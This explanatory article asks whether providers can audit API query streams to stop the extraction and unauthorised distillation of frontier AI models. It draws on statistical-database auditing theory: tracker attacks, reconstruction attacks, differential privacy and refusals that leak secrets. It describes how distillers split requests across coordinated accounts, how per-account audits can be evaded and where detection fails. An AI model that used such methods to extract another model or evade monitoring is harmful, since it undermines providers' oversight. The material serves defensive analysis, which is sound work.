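# Can auditing query streams stop the extraction and distillation of frontier AI models?

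## What is query auditing, and what could be taken through an API?

Query auditing means examining the questions people ask an information system, and the answers they receive, to decide whether something secret has leaked. Computer scientists developed it from the 1970s on for statistical databases, which hold records about individuals but give out only totals, averages and other summaries. Answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. For example, someone who learns the total salary of a five-person office, and then the total for everyone except the manager, can subtract to find the manager's salary.

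Companies that sell access to large AI models are in a comparable position. They keep the model on computers they control and answer customers' questions over the internet. A few of those customers want more than the answers, such as a copy of the model, training material for a rival, or text that the model memorised from its training data. Since the companies receive every question, they might hope to notice or stop such customers by watching what they ask.

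### What a provider sells and what it records

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A customer opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The sample request in *Accessing the API*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains little more than the key, the name of a model, a limit on the length of the reply and a message, called the prompt. The provider runs the model on the prompt and returns an answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that such interfaces usually allow only this exchange and do not reveal the model's architecture or its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An outsider therefore has to work from the answers.

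Providers bill by the token, a piece of text that may be a word or part of one. A Claude token is roughly three and a half English characters, according to older Anthropic documentation. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on general sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with half off for bulk jobs that can wait. A million answers of a thousand tokens each would therefore cost $40,000, or $20,000 at the bulk rate, plus the cost of the prompts. A company that trains its own large models can easily afford that, so price alone is not much of a barrier.

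A provider's query stream is the full sequence of requests it receives, from one account or from all of them. The provider also has much information besides the text of each request. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, written for consumers and not for the content of business customers, lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, IP addresses (the network addresses of connections), device types, time zones and access times. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing.

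Providers generally do not keep the text itself for long. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Customers approved for zero data retention can have their content excluded from these logs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content from the API by default, except for its most capable models, but it may keep material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years.

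Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for these models because, as its *Covered Models* explains, some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. The examples in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* include espionage, data extortion, and a customer who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Distillation is not among them, but the same reasoning applies to it at least as well. OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with customers whose data it promises not to store. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks for these customers judge each interaction by itself, while some serious risks show only across several interactions or coordinated accounts. OpenAI proposes an automated system that looks across related interactions and gives its staff only the category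 and severity of an alert, without the content.

A provider may not hold the whole query stream, even if it retains everything it can. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and text that Anthropic requires those platforms to retain stays within the cloud company's environment. A customer who spreads requests over several routes leaves a partial record on each.

### Three things worth taking

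Model stealing means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or to build a copy that behaves the same. Zhao and colleagues call the original the target model and the copy the substitute model. They define fidelity as how closely the two match, and query efficiency as the ability to learn the most from the fewest questions. An attacker can become more efficient during the attack, because early answers show which later questions will be most informative. An auditor might be able to detect this, since questions chosen for their information value may look different from questions people ask because they want the answer.

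Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The developer collects prompts and the stronger model's answers, then adjusts the weaker model until it produces similar answers. The developer can also target a particular skill, for example by collecting only answers about code to build a better coding model. The distinction between distillation and model stealing is unclear. Zhao and colleagues count inexpensive imitations of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, as model extraction, although such imitation requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

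Training-data extraction is getting a model to output text that it memorised in training. A suitable prompt can make the model reproduce some passages word for word. The extracted information often belongs to a third party, such as a publisher or a person whose phone number appeared on a web page.

| Threat | The secret | What the attacker must collect | What would count as prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
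| Model stealing | The parameters, or the model's behaviour as a whole | Answers to questions that pin down how the model responds | No affordable set of answers yields the parameters or a close copy |
| Distillation | A skill, such as writing code or using software tools | Many good answers in the chosen field, preferably with the reasoning behind them | A rival that trains on the answers gains nothing that matters from them |
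| Training-data extraction | Particular passages of text | Outputs that contain a passage, whole or in parts | No protected passage comes out, at once or piece by piece |

Database researchers use "compromise" for the point at which the answers given so far reveal a protected value, exactly or with high probability. The idea applies well to memorised passages, because an auditor can write down the protected text and compare it with the model's output. It also applies to parameters, which are definite numbers. Distillation has no obvious point of compromise, because each good answer conveys a little of the skill, the hundred-thousandth much like the first. A provider cannot withhold those answers without also withholding what honest customers pay for.

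Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves the word "attack" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that the original developer has not authorised. Query auditing is concerned with this unauthorised kind, so "distillation" refers to it from here on.

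However, an auditor cannot tell from a prompt alone whether its use is authorised. In its February 2026 account, Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it had seen used at scale, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many real analysts might send such a prompt. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Volume is better evidence than wording, but it can have innocent explanations. A firm testing its own product on thousands of cases, or a university group building a benchmark, will also send long runs of nearly identical requests. Because customers with opposite purposes can use exactly the same technique, an auditor has to identify the purpose as well as the technique.

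### Auditing after the answer and before it

In the classical setting, a program called the auditor stands between the questioner and the database. According to Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, it checks whether the answer to a new query, combined with the answers to all the earlier ones, reveals something. If it does, the auditor refuses to answer. This is online auditing, which takes queries one at a time and tries to prevent a breach. Offline auditing checks a finished collection of queries and answers for forbidden disclosures, so it can detect a breach only after the fact. Offline auditing is closer to the everyday sense of the word audit, which *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) defines as examining past actions to check whether they conformed to official policies.

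Either kind needs a policy to check against. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) lists what an offline database auditor needs: a batch of queries already answered, a "forbidden view" (the part of the data that should have stayed confidential) and a definition of suspiciousness. The paper compares several definitions, which differ in how surely they catch a disclosure and how hard they are to compute. A company that sells a language model has the batch of queries. For training-data extraction, it can also describe the forbidden view, at least if it knows which texts it wants to protect. For distillation, it would have to describe a skill and say how many demonstrations of it are too many for one customer.

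For a language model, an offline audit might mean searching a month of logs for groups of accounts that have been gathering training material. An online audit means deciding whether to answer each request, based on all earlier requests, while the customer waits, so it has to be fast. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, a paper about databases of numbers, calls high efficiency the primary requirement for online auditing and describes existing methods as slow and memory-intensive. Free text is harder to reason about than sums. An offline auditor has more time but can only examine what the provider kept. If text is deleted after 30 days, the auditor can never see all of a six-month campaign at once, unless something in it was flagged early on.

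### Detecting, attributing, slowing and preventing

People who say that a defence against extraction works may have any of four aims in mind. Detection means noticing that someone is taking something, and attribution means finding out who it is. Slowing extraction means making it more expensive or reducing how much is taken. Prevention means keeping the secret safe even from a patient and well-funded opponent. Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a provider that detects a campaign and closes its accounts does not recover the answers the opponent has already saved.

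Attribution relies on different evidence from detection. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, the content of the prompts could suggest that somebody was collecting training data, but Anthropic attributed the campaigns to named laboratories mostly on the basis of other records. These included matching IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Shared payment methods helped link some of the accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

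A large reduction in the data distillers collect can slow distillation without preventing it, and the two are easy to confuse. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that its newer methods had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. If the cut applied evenly to every attempt, a distiller would need between ten and a hundred times as many attempts to collect the same amount. Whether that would stop the distiller depends on how much data its model needs and how much it is willing to spend.

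### What an alarm is worth

A detector's usefulness depends on three rates. The detection rate is the share of guilty cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are guilty, and it is the easiest of the three to leave out of published claims.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and a hundred of them belong to distillation campaigns. A detector with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag 90 of those hundred accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a campaign. If the provider closed every flagged account, almost everyone it cut off would be an ordinary customer. The detector might still work well as a first filter, if another method could separate the campaign accounts from the rest.

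A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit, because 1 percent of requests, 1 percent of accounts and 1 percent of accounts per week are very different burdens. If a detector flags 1 percent of innocent accounts each week, independently of earlier weeks, about 41 percent of innocent accounts will be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably be flagged repeatedly, which lowers that share but is hard on them.

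A provider can improve on this arithmetic in two ways. It can get more information from the queries themselves, for instance by judging groups of accounts together, or it can use other evidence, such as who pays, where the connection comes from, what another company has seen, or whether a suspiciously similar model appears on the market some months later. It is unclear how far the first approach can go before the provider needs the second. In the extreme case, two customers send identical requests but only one has permission to train on the answers, and no analysis of the queries can tell them apart. Real campaigns may be much easier to detect, though their operators may learn to hide them better.

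## What can an auditor of a statistical database guarantee?

Query auditing began with statistical databases, and its firmest results are still there. The secrets in such a database are numbers, the queries follow a fixed form, and a leak has an exact definition, so researchers could prove that some rules work and show precisely how others fail.

The usual model has n people, each with one private number, labelled x1 to xn. A user picks a group of people and asks for the sum of their numbers, the largest number, or a count of those with some property. A count is a sum in which each person contributes 1 or 0. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) defines a database as compromised when every database that would produce the answers a user has received has the same value for some person, and the user did not know that value beforehand.

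In their example, nine people have donated to political parties, and users can obtain only the totals for donors who share an attribute, such as an industry or a region. Each total covers three donors. The sugar donors gave $120,000 and the northeastern donors gave $90,000. Two donors belong to both groups, so subtracting the totals shows that the remaining sugar donor, from the west, gave $30,000 more than the remaining northeastern donor, who works in steel. Anyone who knows that the steel donor gave $60,000 can work out that the western sugar donor gave $90,000. A user without that knowledge needs more totals, but the twelve available are enough to work out all nine donations.

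### Limits on the size of a group

An obvious precaution is to refuse queries about small groups. The rule also needs an upper limit, to block the kind of subtraction that exposed the office manager's salary. With a minimum group size of k in a database of n people, the system answers only queries that cover between k and n − k people.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that users can almost always get around this rule. Their sample database holds twelve university employees, and k is 2, so the system answers queries about two to ten people. It refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, because Dodd is the only one. But a user can ask for the total salary of all women (five people, $90,000) and of women who are not computer science professors (four people, $75,000), then subtract to get Dodd's salary, $15,000.

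The second of those groups is an individual tracker, a description that helps a user reach one particular person indirectly. Finding it requires some knowledge of that person, and each new target needs a new tracker. Denning and colleagues went further with the general tracker, a single group that works for every target. Any group T will do if it contains at least 2k and at most n − 2k people. Let q stand for the sum over a group, and let C be the small group that the system refuses to discuss. Then:

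q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The formula works because everyone belongs either to T or to its complement. Adding C to each of these groups and summing the two counts therefore counts the members of C twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the count for C. T and its complement each add enough people to C for both queries to pass the size rule.

In the sample database, the seven men can serve as T. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000, and the women, who already include Dodd, earn $90,000. The total for everyone is the men's $104,000 plus the women's $90,000, or $194,000. The formula gives 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, so the user again learns that Dodd earns $15,000. The queries mention a department only to describe Dodd, and the user can reuse the men as a tracker against any other employee.

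Raising the minimum group size, k, does not help much. A general tracker can exist whenever k is at most a quarter of n, the number of people in the database. A double tracker, which uses two overlapping groups, extends the method to a third of n. In a database of 1,200 people with sufficiently varied records, a double tracker is therefore still available when k is 400. At that setting, users could ask only about groups of 400 to 800 people, which would make the database nearly useless for research.

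Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Jan Schlörer, who had invented the individual tracker, that often more than 99 percent of the possible groups are general trackers if the values in each category are equally common. A user can then find one by guessing. Varied records make a database worth querying, but they also make a tracker more likely to exist.

### Limits on overlap

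Trackers depend on pairs of queries that cover nearly the same people, so a second kind of rule limits how much queries may overlap. Dobkin and colleagues proved what such a rule achieves under three conditions. Every query asks for the sum of exactly k values, any two queries share at most r people, and the user knows m of the values in advance. To learn one more value, the user then needs at least this many queries:

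1 + (k − m − 1)/r

The proof is a counting argument. To isolate one value, the user must add and subtract answers until every other unknown value cancels, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query includes k values. At most m + 1 of these can remain, the target and the m values the user already knows, so the other k − m − 1 must appear again in later queries, each of which can repeat at most r of them.

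Suppose that each query covers 100 people, any two queries may share at most ten, and the user knows none of the values in advance. The formula gives 10.9, so the user needs at least eleven queries, and a system that stops after ten is safe. If the user already knows 50 of the values, the formula gives 5.9 and only five queries are safe. The guarantee thus depends on how much the user knew before the first query, which no query log contains.

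The formula gives a minimum, and actual attacks may need more queries. If each query covers ten people and any two queries share at most one person, the user needs at least ten queries. The attack that Dobkin and colleagues constructed takes 19, and it works only if the database has at least 91 people. Under these limits, a database of fewer than 55 people is safe against any number of queries, because it has too few people to form the overlapping queries an attack requires.

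Overlap limits therefore give a real guarantee, but they severely restrict the queries a system can answer. With groups of ten and an overlap of at most one, no pair of people can appear together in two queries. A database of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs and each query uses up 45 of them, so the system can only ever answer 11,100 different queries, and far fewer if it also has to stop at the provably safe number. The limits also suit ordinary statistical work badly, because a researcher who wants average income by region and then by age needs groups of different sizes that overlap a great deal.

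### The exact test for sums

Both kinds of limit allow or refuse a query based on its shape. An auditor who remembers every earlier query can do better by computing whether the answers together determine anyone's number.

For sums, this needs only linear algebra. The auditor represents each query as a row of n entries, with a 1 for each person the query includes and a 0 for everyone else. The span of a set of rows is every row a user can make by multiplying them by constants and adding the results. The answers expose a person's value exactly when the span of the answered queries' rows contains that person's unit vector, the row with a 1 in that person's position and 0s elsewhere.

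Suppose a database holds one value for each of three people and has answered two queries: x1 + x2 = 90 and x2 + x3 = 110. The query rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and no linear combination of them yields a unit vector. The true values might be 40, 50 and 60, but 41, 49 and 61 would give the same answers. Adding any amount to the first and third values and subtracting it from the second leaves both sums unchanged, so these two answers don't reveal anyone's value.

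Now a user asks for x1 + x3. This query's row is (1, 0, 1), and its true answer is 100. Adding the first and third rows and subtracting the second gives (2, 0, 0). The same operation on the answers gives 90 + 100 − 110 = 80, so x1 = 40, and the other two values follow. The auditor must refuse the third query, although it has the same form as the first two and would have been harmless had it come first.

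Xiong's lecture slides *Statistical Databases* describe a 1982 system called Audit Expert that automates this test. It stores the answered queries as a matrix and keeps only rows that do not follow from the others. If simplifying the matrix produces a row with a single nonzero entry, that row indicates a disclosure. For n people, the matrix never needs more than n rows, however many queries users send, so the auditor can discard the full log without losing relevant information. Checking a new query takes on the order of n² arithmetic operations. For 10,000 people, that is about a hundred million, which a modern computer can do quickly.

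The test uses only the groups in the queries, not the private numbers. Users could therefore predict each refusal themselves and learn nothing from it, whereas an auditor that bases its decisions on the private numbers can leak information by refusing.

The guarantee covers exact disclosure of numbers that could take any value. In the example, if the numbers are salaries and cannot be negative, the first two answers already show that x1 lies between 0 and 90. If the first answer had been zero, it alone would have revealed two salaries. An auditor who also wants to prevent close estimates can calculate the lowest and highest values for each person that fit all the answers, and refuse to answer when that range becomes too narrow. This requires solving many optimisation problems for each new query, which is why the interval-based auditors for numerical databases are slow.

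Other kinds of query, such as maxima, need other tests. In Shmatikov's example, the larger of y1 and y2 is 9, and the larger of y1 and y3 is 4. The second answer means that y1 is at most 4, so y2 must be 9. In general, an auditor can find the upper limit on each person's value by taking the smallest maximum among the queries that include them. An answer exposes a person's value when it equals the upper limit for that person and for nobody else in the query.

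Even medians can reveal an individual's data, although a median doesn't show whose value it is. If users can ask for the median of any k people, where k is odd, Dobkin and colleagues showed that about one and a half times k queries are enough to learn somebody's exact value. For groups of nine, 17 queries are enough. Auditing is harder when users can mix query types. According to Xiong, no efficient algorithm can audit sums and maxima together unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

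### Secrets that are only yes or no

Auditing becomes much harder when each secret is a single bit, such as whether a person has a certain disease, because the span test no longer catches every leak.

Shmatikov's slides illustrate this with four secrets and three answers: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the secrets can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many solutions, because x can be any number t, with y = t, z = 1 − t and w = 1 − 2t. The answers therefore pass the span test. But if each secret must be 0 or 1, t cannot be 1, because w would then be −1. So t must be 0, which means x and y are 0, z and w are 1, and the three answers have revealed all four secrets.

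An auditor of yes-or-no data therefore has to consider which combinations of zeros and ones fit the answers, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional person. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) states the problem precisely: given a list of groups and the sum for each group, is there a person whose value is the same in every solution made of zeros and ones? Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that this problem is coNP-complete. Two solutions that differ for a particular person are enough to prove that the person's value has not leaked, but proving that it has leaked may require ruling out an enormous number of alternatives. There is probably no algorithm that handles every case efficiently, because one would prove that P = NP.

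Jonsson and Krokhin explain the hardness through a known puzzle. For bits, the equation x + y + z = 1 means that exactly one of the three is 1. Deciding whether a long list of such equations can all hold at once is one of the standard hard (NP-complete) problems of computer science. Adding one extra person, v, to every group turns the puzzle into an audit of truthful answers. Each equation becomes x + y + z + v = 1, and setting v to 1 and everyone else to 0 always satisfies the whole list. Setting v to 0 gives back the original equations, so v can be 0 only if the original puzzle has a solution. An auditor who could always tell whether the answers reveal v could therefore solve the puzzle.

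The result concerns the worst case. Many actual collections of queries may be easy to audit, and an auditor can avoid the hard computation by refusing more often than necessary. Shmatikov describes one such rule, under which the auditor answers only if each person has a counterpart with the opposite bit who appears in exactly the same queries. The answers then reveal nobody's bit, because swapping the bits within any pair would leave every answer unchanged. The rule is quick to check, but it denies many harmless queries, and the auditor must look at the secret bits to apply it.

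### Treating all users as one person

All these tests depend on a complete history of what the questioner has learned. An auditor who keeps a separate history for each account can miss an attack by two accounts that share their answers. In the three-person example, Alice could ask for x1 + x2 and x2 + x3, and Bob for x1 + x3. Neither could calculate any individual value alone, but they could calculate all three by combining their answers.

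The safe response is for the auditor to assume that all users collude and check each query against everything anyone has ever asked. Splitting queries across accounts then no longer evades the audit, even if the auditor can't tell which accounts belong together.

Auditing makes the database less useful to honest users. After Alice's two queries, the auditor must refuse to tell Bob x1 + x3, even if he has never met her and has asked nothing before. It must also refuse to tell him the total for all three people, because subtracting Alice's first answer from it would reveal x3. Xiong lists this loss of usefulness for legitimate users among the main problems of auditing, along with the need to keep a large record of past queries.

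Call an answer new if nobody could have calculated it from earlier answers. For sums of unrestricted numbers, n new answers determine all n values in the database, so the auditor can allow at most n − 1 of them, shared among all users for as long as the data stay the same. After that, users can obtain only what follows from earlier answers. Early users can therefore use up everyone's allowance, by accident or on purpose. The database manager can reduce the damage by answering the most important queries before opening the system to the public, but has to know in advance which they are.

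How soon the limit matters depends on the size of the database. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor of sum queries needs to refuse few of them when the database is large. This is encouraging for a census with millions of records and a modest number of researchers. A company that sells answers to the public is in a worse position, because customers keep arriving and paying for new answers. If it applied the collusion assumption literally, one heavy customer could end the service for all the others.

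### Approximate answers and the reconstruction theorem

If exact answers are the problem, a database could give slightly inaccurate ones. Statisticians had considered this from early on. Other controls had a poor record, and Denning wrote in 1980 that, with few exceptions, those proposed so far were either easy to circumvent or impractical. The difficulty with inaccurate answers was knowing how much error would be enough to protect the data.

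*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) found a threshold for the error needed to protect privacy. Its database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and users ask how many people in a chosen group have a 1. The system may add any error below some maximum to each answer. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates the two main results, which differ in how many queries the attacker can make.

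The first attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ queries. If every answer is within αn of the truth, the attacker can recover all but 4αn of the bits. For example, if the errors are at most 5 percent of the population (α = 0.05), the attacker can recover at least 80 percent of the bits. To do so, the attacker finds any list of bits that fits every answer to within αn. If that list were wrong about more than 4αn people, it would have either a 0 in place of a 1 for more than 2αn of them, or a 1 in place of a 0 for more than 2αn of them. One of the queries covers exactly the people with that mistake. On that query the list and the truth differ by more than 2αn, so they cannot both be within αn of the answer.

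This attack is impossible in practice, since even 100 people would require about 10³⁰ queries. The second attacker asks about random groups and needs only a number of queries proportional to n. The attacker then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find fractions between 0 and 1 that fit the noisy answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. With high probability this recovers all but about α²n² of the secrets, up to a constant factor. The attack therefore succeeds when the error in each answer, αn, is well below the square root of n.

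The square root of the population is 100 for 10,000 people, or 1 percent, and 1,000 for a million people, or 0.1 percent. If a system answers roughly as many random queries as it has people, with errors much smaller than the square root, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all its secret data, however the system chooses the errors. Cohen and colleagues note that an efficient version of the attack works even if only three-quarters of the answers have small errors. Ordinary queries can be sufficient, such as counts of people who share a few attributes like eye colour, hair colour and month of birth.

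Errors above the threshold stop this attack but do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that secretly picks half the people at random and answers every query from their records alone. No attacker could reconstruct three-quarters of the database, because half the records don't affect the answers, but the system might reveal everything about the people it picked.

Reconstruction also works in practice. Some of the same researchers successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial system whose designers had tried to prevent reconstruction while adding less noise than the theorem suggests is necessary. In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated reconstruction on a much larger scale, which led it to adopt a different kind of protection for the 2020 census.

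### Differential privacy

That protection is differential privacy, which grew directly out of the reconstruction results. To determine what a user could infer, auditors must make assumptions about what the user knows, whom they work with and how much computing power they have. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues laid its foundations in 2006 with a system that calculates the true answer, adds random noise from a carefully chosen distribution and returns the result.

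The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability, and the database manager chooses ε (epsilon), with smaller values giving stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5 percent more likely. Even a user who already knows every other record can therefore learn very little from the output about whether the remaining person's bit is 0 or 1. A looser version adds a small constant δ (delta) to the right-hand side, which allows a small additional chance of a larger leak.

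Counts are easy to protect in this way. One person can change a count by at most 1, so adding noise from the Laplace distribution satisfies the definition if the average size of the noise is 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero. When ε is 0.1, the average error is ten people, which would ruin a count of 20 but hardly matters in a count of 5,000.

Privacy losses add up over repeated queries. A hundred counts, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of up to 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, that offers almost no protection. To hold the combined ε at 0.1, the manager would have to raise the average error of each answer from ten people to 1,000. More careful accounting, using the looser version of the definition, lets the noise grow only with about the square root of the number of queries. For n queries, the noise is around the square root of n, the same scale as Dinur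 and Nissim's threshold. Cohen and colleagues observe that, in some cases, differential privacy can therefore be achieved with only slightly more error than the level at which reconstruction succeeds.

Differential privacy solved several of the auditors' problems, including the need to guess what users already know and to solve a coNP-complete problem before each answer. But the manager has a limited privacy budget, the total ε that all answers may use. If the system must protect against collusion, all users share one budget, and early users can still exhaust it.

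Giving each account its own budget brings back the loophole that Alice and Bob exploited. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) examines this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a service fetches documents from a customer's collection and a language model uses them to answer questions. When the service adds noise to the document search in one common way, the combined leakage to k cooperating accounts grows with the square root of k, so a hundred accounts would together obtain about ten times the leakage that the service allows for each.

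Differential privacy also protects only information about individuals. Dwork and colleagues describe its purpose as letting users learn about a population as a whole while protecting the individuals in it. Developers can therefore train language models with differential privacy to protect a phone number that appears in a single training document. But a distiller wants skills such as writing code, which a model learns from patterns across a vast number of documents, and differential privacy is designed to let users learn such patterns.

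## When does a refusal give the secret away?

A user who knows the auditor's rule can work out why it refused a query, and sometimes the reason is enough to reveal the secret. Yet the auditing rules for statistical databases mostly treat a refusal as the safe choice, since a user who gets no answer seems to learn nothing.

### How a refusal reveals three values

Shmatikov credits the standard example to Kobbi Nissim, co-author of the reconstruction result. Three people each have a private value, which can be any real number. A user asks for the sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest value. The auditor looks up the true answer and refuses if that answer, combined with the sum, would reveal anyone's value.

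The user can go through the possible answers too. The largest value can't be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it is above 5, say 7, any of the three people could have it, and the other two could share the remaining 8 in many ways, so the answer doesn't reveal anyone's value. If it is exactly 5, all three values must be 5. The auditor refuses only in that last case, so refusing reveals all three values, just as answering would.

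The same thing can happen with a single type of query. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) gives an example in which a user knows that the largest of four people's values is 10 and asks for the largest of the first three. If the answer is below 10, it would show that the fourth person's value is 10, so the auditor refuses. If the answer is 10, the auditor can give it, because the user can't tell which of the three people has that value. A refusal therefore reveals that the fourth person's value is 10.

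A refusal can also give values away later, when the auditor answers another query. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop users from narrowing anyone's value to a range of width 1 (a slight simplification of another example in Shmatikov's slides). A user asks for d1 + d2, and the auditor refuses. It refuses only if the sum is at most 1 or at least 199, so both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for d2 + d3. The auditor doesn't consider what its refusal revealed, so it judges the query safe and answers 50. Since d2 can't be 99 or more, the user now knows that d1 and d2 are between 0 and 1, and that d3 is between 49 and 50.

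Even a minimum group size leaks a little information when users describe a group instead of listing its members. In the university database, the refusal to total the salaries of female computer science professors showed that the group contained either at most one person or nearly everyone.

### Why random refusals do not repair this

One fix is to refuse some harmless queries too, so that a refusal no longer proves the query was dangerous. Suppose the auditor refuses every dangerous query and one harmless query in ten, chosen at random. After learning that the sum is 15, the user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that all three values are 5.

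In a thousand such situations, ten would be dangerous, and the auditor would refuse in all ten. It would also refuse in 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Of the 109 refusals, only ten would therefore occur when the values are all 5. A refusal no longer makes the user certain of the secret, but it raises the probability from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

If the auditor makes a new random choice each time, the user can repeat the question. A second refusal raises the probability of the dangerous case to about 50 percent, and a third raises it to 91 percent. In general, if the auditor refuses a share p of harmless queries, each refusal multiplies the odds of the dangerous case by 1/p. Even if the auditor refuses half of all harmless queries, the user needs only ten refusals to reach 91 percent, and refusing that many makes the database far less useful to everyone else.

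The auditor could decide once whether to refuse each query and repeat that decision whenever the query is asked again. But after asking for the largest value, the user can ask for the smallest, and then for the gap between the two. All three queries are dangerous in exactly the same case, when all three values are 5. If the auditor makes a separate random choice for each query, three refusals again put the probability of that case at 91 percent. To prevent this, the auditor would have to recognise every group of queries that share a dangerous case and make a single choice for the whole group. Because the auditor always refuses dangerous queries, random refusals hide the secret completely only if it always refuses harmless ones too.

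### Simulatable auditing

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) solved the problem of refusals leaking information by requiring the auditor to use only the new query, the earlier queries and the replies to them when deciding whether to answer. The auditor may not use the private values or the true answer to the new query until it has decided to answer. The journal version was published as *Denials leak information* (2013).

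The name comes from a thought experiment in which a second program, the simulator, receives the same queries and earlier answers but has no access to the database. If the simulator can reproduce the auditor's decisions, those decisions reveal nothing about the data beyond what the earlier answers already revealed. A user could then run the simulator to find out whether the auditor would refuse a query before asking it.

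Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let "history" stand for everything the user has asked and received, including the text of the new query. Then:

Pr[data | history, refusal] = Pr[data | history] × Pr[refusal | data, history] / Pr[refusal | history]

A simulatable auditor decides from the history alone, so given the history, the chance of a refusal doesn't depend on the data. The last two probabilities are therefore equal and cancel out, and a refusal doesn't change the user's beliefs about the data. The argument still holds if the auditor makes random choices, as long as they don't depend on the data.

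Such an auditor needs a rule that works without the true answer. Under the usual rule, the auditor considers every set of values that fits the history and refuses if the answer would expose someone in any of them. After the auditor has given a sum of 15, the values could be 5, 5 and 5, so it refuses to give the largest value, whatever the real values are.

The drawback is that the auditor also refuses many queries with harmless answers. If the values are 2, 4 and 9 and the user already knows their sum, the auditor could reveal that the largest is 9 without exposing anyone, but it must refuse anyway. The user can't get both answers by asking in the other order either. Once the user knows that the largest value is 9, the auditor must refuse to give the sum, because a sum of 27 would show that all three values are 9.

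Researchers have applied the same remedy outside statistical databases. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a system that refuses a query if the answer would let an attacker assign a probability above 0.15 to the true secret. Suppose the secret is a person's age, and the attacker considers the ten ages from 21 to 30 equally likely. The attacker asks whether the person is 30. "No" would leave nine ages with a probability of about 0.11 each, which the policy allows, but "yes" would reveal the secret. A system that checks only the true answer would refuse exactly when the person is 30, so the refusal would reveal the age. The system therefore has to check every possible age and refuse the question whatever the person's age is.

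### What the auditor can prove for maxima and sums

Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that, for maximum queries and under the exact definition of compromise, an auditor can efficiently check every possible data set, even though there are infinitely many.

The proof relies on the fact that whether a new answer exposes someone depends only on its order relative to the earlier answers. If the only earlier answer was 10, the answer to a new maximum query can be below 10, equal to 10 or above 10, and 3 and 4 count as the same case. With t different earlier answers, there are at most 2t + 1 cases to check, one for each earlier answer and one for each gap between or beyond them.

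In Deng's example, where the largest of four values is 10, this auditor always refuses to give the largest of the first three, because an answer below 10 would reveal that the fourth person has the 10. It can still give the largest of the first two. If the answer is 10, either of those two could have it, and if the answer is lower, either of the other two could.

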